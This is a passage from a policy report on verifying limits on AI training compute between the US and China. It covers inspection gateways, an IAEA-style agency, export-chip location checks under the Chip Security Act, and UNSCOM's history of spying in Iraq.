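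Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is designed to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of hidden work, but it doesn't directly detect the work. It relies on guards and sensors to make sure nobody sends data out through another cable, a radio or a suitcase full of disks.

This design relies less on vetting than the one from Baker and colleagues, with good reason. Cankaya and colleagues cite a recent survey which concluded that no single technique could assure a state that a capable adversary had not tampered with a chip. Joint vetting may be enough for a simple power meter but not for an advanced processor. In the MIRI working paper, Cankaya proposes that a country trust only processors it has made itself, even after an inspection, and that the results from several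 machines be compared.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots that are testing parts of these systems. Amodo, an engineering firm that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. A startup called Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Lucid's arrangement should produce more convincing evidence, because the people who built the equipment don't decide how to test it. Both pilots are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

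Even perfect equipment would not remove every worry about secrets, because re-running a workload requires the operator to put its code and model into a machine that a rival helps to run. Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Such a government would probably accept the limits on cables long before it accepted re-running.

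### Who would do the inspecting

Baker and colleagues leave open which organisation should carry out the checks. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines records of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. An AI inspectorate could copy most of these methods, tracking chips instead of nuclear material. But it would have no good substitute for environmental samples. Inspectors can find particles from secret nuclear work years later, but a finished training run leaves no similar residue.

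*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators instead of replacing them. Countries without a regulator that met its standards would lose the right to import advanced chips. That could put pressure on many countries, but much less on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or on China, which is building its own chip industry.

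An inspectorate would also need somebody to act on its findings. The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to other bodies, above all the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency that worked the same way could expose a violation by either country but could not count on the Council to punish it. The main penalty would be the other country's decision to stop limiting its own AI development.

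Staffing would be difficult too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as possible today but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judged the strictest level of AI audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception.

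China has accepted inspectors from international bodies more readily than from rival states, which favours an international agency. But the INF inspectors searched hard because a hidden missile would have threatened their own country. An agency could keep some of that motive by putting both Americans and Chinese on its teams. Cankaya also suggests mixed teams, because inspectors from different backgrounds can watch one another.

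An international agency would still depend on national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such services, and that states would take on new risks if they let an international body spy on them. The international agency would have to decide which tips to believe, including tips from services that wanted to embarrass a rival.

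### Undeclared chips and better algorithms

The most serious technical objection is that inspectors may not know about every chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on policing known data centres than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

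Epoch AI found the locations of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of them, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, had no known owner. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with declarations and legal powers should do much better, though they would start with millions of chips already in use.

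According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Under the assumptions in the accounting example, 10,000 chips would reach the illustrative cap of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A state could therefore break the cap within a month at a site that satellites might miss, using about one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier chips.

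Better algorithms make this worse. If they cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, 1,000 chips could train it in the same 29 days. The two countries could lower the cap to match, but then inspectors would have to watch many more sites, including much smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart add that a state might spread one training run across several small data centres, none of which would look capable of it alone.

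Both blueprints therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory to a declared data centre, perhaps using location checks built into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work even at low thresholds. If it did, the hidden stock of chips could not grow, and inspectors would only have to find chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would also become outdated, although better algorithms would make them more useful in the meantime.

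Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given level of AI out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against weaker ones that will eventually spread. On this view, a cap gives the two countries time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

A cap on training compute would be a crude rule even if inspectors could check it perfectly. The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, and developers can make a model much more capable after the main run. Cankaya doubts that totals of training compute reveal enough, and wants evidence that identifies every computing task. This evidence would allow much better rules, such as a ban on using models that had not passed safety tests, but collecting it would require far more intrusive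 equipment than checking a cap.

### Whether either government wants this

Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide political commitment like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such commitment exists. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. That answer leaves more room for verification than a flat refusal, since checks could address his stated worry.

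More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in July 2026, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the letter, the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

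By September, fear of catastrophe had helped put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The meeting produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit that an inspector could check.

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They also discussed how to do verification research that both countries would trust. They did not claim the methods were ready, and called for more testing with public authorities and companies.

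Joint research is a sensible place to start, because it requires neither country to slow down or admit an inspector to a frontier laboratory. The two governments could build a gateway together, install it in an ordinary data centre and invite each other's experts to try to defeat it. They might treat the research as a substitute for an agreement. But several of the methods need years of work, and a government that waits for a crisis to begin that work will have little more than inspectors, cameras and slow cables to rely on.

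## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States can check where American AI chips are without an agreement with China. Its export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and they still apply when a foreign buyer resells a chip. The US government can therefore make location checks a condition of export. This monitoring is one-sided, because China has no say in how the checks work and gets no matching right to check anything in the United States.

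Location checks are mainly meant to catch smugglers, who usually send chips through a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has too few people to follow every shipment.

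### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a group of representatives led by Bill Huizenga introduced a House version six days later. The original House text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before export. It would also have required licensed exporters to report any credible sign that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

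The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. This version allows a year instead of 180 days and lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing $12 million up to 2031.

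Huizenga offered a similar text in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists three main options:

- **On-site audits.** Someone periodically visits the approved site and counts the chips.
- **Company attestations.** An American company, or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, certifies that it can account for all its chips. An American company must also show that it has kept control of them throughout.
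- **Location signals.** A trusted server sends a message, or "ping", to the chip and times the reply.

The department could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could carry out the Act without sending signals to any chips.

Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after the Act passed. The June amendment weakened the duty to report by changing the committee's wording from a rule that "includes" a reporting requirement to one that "may include" it.

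That change matters because sellers have little reason to look for smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, and the companies that build servers around them are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. They are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but an attestation still relies on companies that profit from selling more chips.

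The Act is not yet law, but it is close. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, said it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The latest official text of that bill is the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dated 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The article doesn't specify which kinds of check would satisfy the requirements.

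### How a reply limits distance

A location signal works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

No reply can outrun light, which travels about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so after a round trip of t milliseconds the chip is at most

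½ × t × 300 = 150t km

from the server. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 km. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of full speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The first figure holds however the signal travels. The second would fail if a smuggler had a faster link, such as a chain of microwave towers.

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If the chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Hanoi is harder to check because the city is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. Even with a server nearby, the chip would have to respond within about one millisecond to show that it isn't in China.

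The method's precision therefore depends heavily on the number and position of the servers. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested it on rented AI chips. In one test the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the method could not tell the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. Another test used 169 measuring points around the world. The nearest gave a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, or 79 km of fibre, and together they placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

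Alpay and Alpay call this kind of timing "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply could be due to distance, congestion or a deliberate pause.

This makes repeated pings useful. Suppose only one in ten replies from a chip at its declared location is fast enough. If the delays are independent, the chance that all of 50 replies are too slow is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A chip in Beijing will never produce a fast enough reply to a server in Singapore, however many pings the server sends. Repetition can reduce false alarms without making it easier to cheat, which few forms of monitoring can do. It won't help an honest data centre whose connection is always slow.

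A system that judges each reply separately has to allow for irregular delays, and a smuggler can use the extra time to relay the message to a chip farther away. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, tried to reduce this allowance by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. In simulations, the spread in reply times fell to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 km of fibre, and the system rejected every relay from 300 km away. With default 5G settings, relays had to be 2,000 km away before the system rejected all of them. The simulated network carried no other traffic, so real results could be worse. The design also needs new hardware, which the June amendment would not direct the Commerce Department to require for location checks.

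### What a fast reply leaves open

A fast reply proves only that the secret key is near the server. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and hard to remove. The difficulty of extracting a key would deter most smugglers, but perhaps not a government.

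A location signal also does not show who is using the chip or what it is computing. It cannot locate a chip sitting in a crate, a serious gap because smuggling often happens in transit.

A location check does have one great advantage over a visual inspection, which is that a fake chip can't sign a message. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme was to ship the real servers to China and show inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers.

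Avellar and Grunewald rate the main ways of checking a chip's location as follows.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access required | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Smugglers can forge papers |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | The owner can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Site visit | High | Invasive | Visits are expensive, and dummies may fool inspectors |
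| Short-notice request to return random chips | High | Relatively invasive | Honest owners lose the use of the chips |
| Location signals | High | Not invasive | They miss chips in transit or storage |

They recommend using signals continuously and saving visits for suspicious cases and risky exports. That seems sensible, since each method covers a weakness in the other. Insiders could help find chips that both methods miss, and some American lawmakers support paying for their tips.

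### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He said its representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

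Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but the account is plausible. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could build a system to transmit limited data, including location. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary cloud servers as reference points. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across several data centres.

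Foster and the industry association could both be partly right. Engineers can time a reply from a cooperative owner's chip today, but no one has shown that the method works on millions of chips when some owners try to defeat it. The experts' timetables therefore differ. Transformer cites an estimate of as little as six months, Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years.

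Cost is a weaker objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system with several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer gives a higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of one shipment of chips that the New York Times found a vendor arranging in Shenzhen, which was worth more than $100 million.

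Nvidia probably worries more about losing its customers' trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that required location checks could make chips less secure. Even a foreign buyer who is unsure of this could prefer a chip without the checks.

### China's response to the H20

China objected before any such requirement existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed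 that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control.

The regulator's accusation was unsupported, but its fear had some basis. The May 2025 bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include shutting them down. A week before the summons, the White House also published a plan to explore location verification.

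Later drafts of the Act were meant to rule out a shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording in the June amendment is narrower, as a Chinese lawyer would notice. Nothing in the Act would direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but the amendment doesn't ban one, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers unchanged.

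Geopolitechs expected the summons to make Chinese companies more cautious about buying the H20. It pointed to Micron, an American memory-chip maker that failed a Chinese security review in 2023 and then lost business even with customers the ruling did not cover. H20 sales were indeed very low. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that they were about $50 million in the latest quarter and that large orders had never come. Kress blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition, so it is impossible to say how much the summons contributed.

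American monitors will see less if Chinese companies turn to domestic chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, and the company has no reason to make them respond to an American server.

### How suspicion grows

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. Location checks cannot detect this, because the chips are where they should be. A Commerce Department rule therefore requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

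Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who rents the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, and rate this as more invasive than a location signal. Closing a gap left by one kind of check therefore tends to require more access, which gives the monitored side more to fear.

In late October the New York Times reported that an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in an alleged Chinese spying plot. Nvidia denied the report, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). China's foreign ministry called it "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China, as AFP reported in *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

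Shepardson and Freifeld report that Huang had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information. Newsroom America said in November that he had resigned, but Shepardson and Freifeld still called him chief executive on 8 December.

CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, is a front for the Chinese government. Those suspicions are unproven, and none of the allegations shows that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang helped anyone smuggle chips. Location signals could establish whether Megaspeed's chips were outside China, but not who controlled the company.

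According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the affair gave momentum to three chip measures in the defence bill, including the tracking requirement. It can't have prompted them, since all three were already going into the Senate's version according to the July report. But it made them harder to oppose and probably made Beijing see them as more hostile.

Both governments have real grounds for suspicion. Smuggling convinces Americans that they need tighter controls, while proposals to track chips convince Chinese officials that American chips are unsafe. Tighter controls also make smuggling more profitable, because Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips legally will pay more for smuggled ones. More smuggling then seems to justify even tighter controls.

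### What could make the checks acceptable

Collecting very little data would help. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would not reveal a chip's exact location or what its owner was doing with it. The server could report only whether the chip was still in its approved country.

The June amendment would allow much more, letting the Commerce Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every controlled chip abroad. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would also help anyone planning to sabotage foreign data centres to find targets, so a government that worries about sabotage will care who holds it as well as how the signals work.

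Owners also need to know that the mechanism does only what its designers claim. Nvidia could publish the code and let foreign experts examine it, much as the two countries might jointly examine the equipment for an AI agreement. But Petrie expects location checks to arrive as a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software), and a later update could add something worse. Experts would have to examine every update, and owners would need a way to confirm that their chips ran the approved version.

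Alpay and Alpay describe a more open alternative. Their method identifies a chip by tiny differences in the time it takes to reach different parts of its memory, so it needs neither a secret key from Nvidia nor special access to the chip. The location measurements come from public servers, and anyone can repeat the calculation. An owner can still cut the power or refuse to run the test, so the method suits owners who want to prove they are honest.

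The monitored country would also want something in return. The Act offers a little to countries such as Malaysia, because its sponsors hope that reliable checks will allow looser export controls and larger shipments, though the June amendment would only require the Commerce Department to report any recommendations for loosening the controls. China would get nothing, not even the reciprocity that helped to sustain the missile inspections, because none of the requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.

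In the two-state game, an honest state accepts monitoring only if it gains more than it loses by being watched. China gains nothing from location checks, so it has a reason to object even to harmless ones. It can't veto the checks, but its companies can stop buying the chips.

A better bargain would let Chinese companies buy a limited number of advanced chips for declared civilian data centres, and keep buying them as long as the chips kept responding to location checks. Each side would then lose something if the checks stopped. The United States would have to accept that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI, but Congress is moving toward tighter export limits. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

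## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the use of inspections for spying

China's fear that checks on American chips could serve other purposes has a precedent. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 until the end of 1998. The United States used the inspections to collect intelligence for itself, while Iraq hid weapons programmes from the inspectors.

### An inspectorate on loan

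After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare these weapons, and UNSCOM had to check the declarations and supervise the destruction. The IAEA did the same for Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors could go anywhere and ask to see anyone. No country was supposed to buy Iraq's oil until it complied. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people had expected the sanctions to make Iraq declare everything quickly.

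UNSCOM expected to last about a year, so it had little reason to build up its own staff. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC, national governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff. They also supplied much of its equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reported that at least 40 other countries contributed, and that Russia sent a senior KGB officer. Large inspection teams travelled through Bahrain, where they were briefed at an American base on the way in and debriefed there on the way out. UNSCOM's encryption also came from a member state. UNSCOM was more concerned about Iraq reading its messages than about countries with the best codebreakers doing so.

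The arrangement brought in scarce expertise, since few people have worked on producing chemical or biological weapons. But it also meant that most inspectors depended on a government with its own interests in Iraq for their salaries and future careers.

### What Iraq hid and what UNSCOM destroyed

A panel chaired by Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed UNSCOM's results in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999). UNSCOM had supervised or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and more than 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had also accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported and overseen the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The panel concluded that "the bulk" of the forbidden programmes was gone.

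Iraq had made the inspectors' work much harder. In April 1991 it declared that it had no biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's chronology. It kept up this deception until 1995, when UNSCOM was closing in and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM's report, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), said Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had already given the Council.

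Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without telling the inspectors. This broke the rules and left Iraq unable to prove later that the weapons no longer existed. Inspectors calculated a "material balance" by taking what Iraq had once owned and subtracting what it had used in its war with Iran and what it had destroyed, then asked about the remainder. In July 1998 they found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it claimed, so thousands might be left. Iraqi officials took the document away from the chief inspector.

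Some of Iraq's excuses failed simple tests. It said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the contents would have decayed long ago. Inspectors sampled similar shells after seven years and found the mustard 94 to 97 percent pure.

But an unexplained remainder can come from poor records rather than hidden weapons. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he had thought the Iraqis were excellent bookkeepers, so he grew suspicious when the figures didn't match. He later accepted that their records were poorer than he had thought, especially those from the chaotic end of the Gulf War. Inspectors who subtract verified computing from a data centre's total capacity could likewise mistake a gap in the records for hidden computing.

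### Two eavesdropping operations

The first press reports of spying appeared on 6 January 1999, in Lynch (1999), *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, and Gellman (1999), *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*. Over the next two months, reporters described two separate operations.

In the first, inspectors carried commercial radio scanners to record the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved this in 1996. In March 1998 the United States took over, installing automatic devices that sent the signals to the National Security Agency, its eavesdropping service. A Washington Post article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* says that the United States gave the new chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy what was relevant to UNSCOM and kept other material for itself. UNSCOM could no longer tell whether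 it was receiving everything relevant.

The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so a legitimate search for weapons also produced information about how to find him. Officials conceded to TIME that the recordings could help identify bombing targets, though they said the help was modest.

The second operation was much harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and in 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had little to do with forbidden weapons. The article relied on documents and anonymous officials.

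| | Radio scanners | Antennas in the relay stations |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein | Ordinary military communications |
| Did UNSCOM's leaders know? | Yes | No, according to the press report |
| Within UNSCOM's mandate? | Yes, but Washington also kept material for itself | No |
| US government's response | Confirmed it in January 1999 | Would neither confirm nor deny it |

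Butler said that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, denied that Washington and UNSCOM's staff had gathered intelligence together in order to weaken Saddam Hussein's government. As Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, this left open whether information collected for one purpose had served another. After the March report, the White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

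Scott Ritter, the inspector who had proposed the scanners, accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out of the operation to gain sole control of the intelligence. Officials replied that the automatic devices protected inspectors from discovery. Ritter also said that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process", according to the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999). He had a grievance, since Washington had cut off his access to the recordings. But he also had first-hand knowledge, and officials confirmed that Washington ended up in control.

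Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas because, he told Gellman, Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. His objection is reasonable, but a skilled engineer might have hidden the equipment well. In 2010 Blix said that some inspectors had certainly come from intelligence services and served both the UN and those services, though he didn't know how often this happened. The account is probably true, but the US government had not confirmed it when the Council was deciding what to do about UNSCOM.

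Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and thought the spying was unlikely to be discovered. The United States would get all of the intelligence but only part of the damage if the spying came out, because the damage would be shared by every country that relies on inspectors. It therefore had reason to take a larger risk than the other members of the Security Council would have accepted.

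### What the scandal changed

UNSCOM's staff left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and three weeks before newspapers first reported the spying, so the reports did not end the inspections. Iraq had been obstructing the inspectors for years. In June 1996, according to UNSCOM's chronology, it turned away an inspection team the day after the Security Council had demanded immediate access.

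The scandal made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the inspection system now had little chance of surviving. Russia, France and China already wanted a softer approach, and Washington suspected aides of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, of leaking the story to get rid of Butler. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. Ekeus thought this was a blunder, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

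Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* says that Iraq rejected the Council's terms because they promised no definite end to sanctions, so the spying was probably not the main reason. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC carried out inspections for nearly four years, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles during that time.

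### UNMOVIC's safeguards

Blix became chairman of UNMOVIC in March 2000. Under the UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), the UN would employ and pay most of the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC bought much of its own equipment and commercial satellite images, and moved its staging post from Bahrain to Cyprus. Governments could give it intelligence but could not expect any in return.

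In practice, some information also went from inspectors back to governments. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that inspectors had probably told governments whether their tips were right. Amorim's panel had also allowed for some discussion with the agencies that supplied information. Without any feedback, an agency can't learn which of its sources are reliable. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that a strict ban on sharing would harm inspections, because inspectors who find a suspicious machine often need more information from the country that sold it.

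A government could also abuse feedback by giving inspectors a false tip about a military base and learning from their answer what was there. A sensible compromise would be to tell the government only whether the inspectors found the forbidden item it described.

The new inspectors got very good access. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including palaces and private homes. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix reported after about 300 inspections that Iraq had let his teams into every site they wanted to see, promptly in all but one case. But he thought Iraq had readmitted inspectors mainly because the United States was preparing for war, so the access is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

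The evidence that the reforms improved trust is somewhat better. UNMOVIC says that its inspectors came from so many countries that Iraq could not plausibly accuse every team of a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC was judging its own work, but the claim is reasonable. The new model also made staffing harder. Governments had given UNSCOM their best experts free of charge, especially in the early years, while UNMOVIC's field teams and analysts competed for a small number of experienced people.

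An employment contract can't stop a technician from secretly working for an intelligence service. Blix said that the IAEA would never have tolerated inspectors with two roles "if we had known it", but UNSCOM's leaders apparently didn't know about the antennas either. Buying equipment independently and letting the host examine it would have protected more directly against spying. UNMOVIC bought most of its equipment independently, though it still used American and French surveillance aircraft.

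The inspectors' independence also did not guarantee that other governments would accept their results. Iraq had destroyed its weapons but could not prove it, and Blix said it was "very hard for them to declare any weapons when they didn't have any". The American-led invasion began two days after the inspectors left.

### Two separate questions

Gellman wrote that Iraq appeared to be hiding weapons programmes, as the United States alleged, and that the United States appeared to be spying through the inspectors, as Iraq alleged. Iraq cited the spying to excuse its resistance to inspections, and American officials cited Iraq's concealment to defend the eavesdropping.

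Spying by inspectors can't explain Iraq's false denial in April 1991 that it had a biological programme, because UNSCOM had not yet carried out any inspections. Iraq's concealment might justify eavesdropping on the units that were moving weapons, but not on ordinary army commanders.

When inspectors spy, outsiders can conclude less from a state's refusal to admit them. Suppose a state with forbidden weapons turns inspectors away 90 percent of the time, and a state without them does so 10 percent of the time. If the two kinds of state are equally likely, a refusal means a 90 percent chance of hidden weapons. If innocent states know that inspectors spy, and therefore refuse 60 percent of the time, that chance falls to 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how spying gives a cheating state better cover even if the state's own behaviour doesn't change.

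Physical evidence is harder to dispute because other people can check it. UNSCOM sent the remains of missile warheads to three laboratories, and all three found chemicals that did not fit Iraq's account. The finding did not depend on trust in the inspectors who had dug up the warheads.

### Limits on access, limits on data and a right to object

Each of the usual remedies addresses a different kind of abuse.

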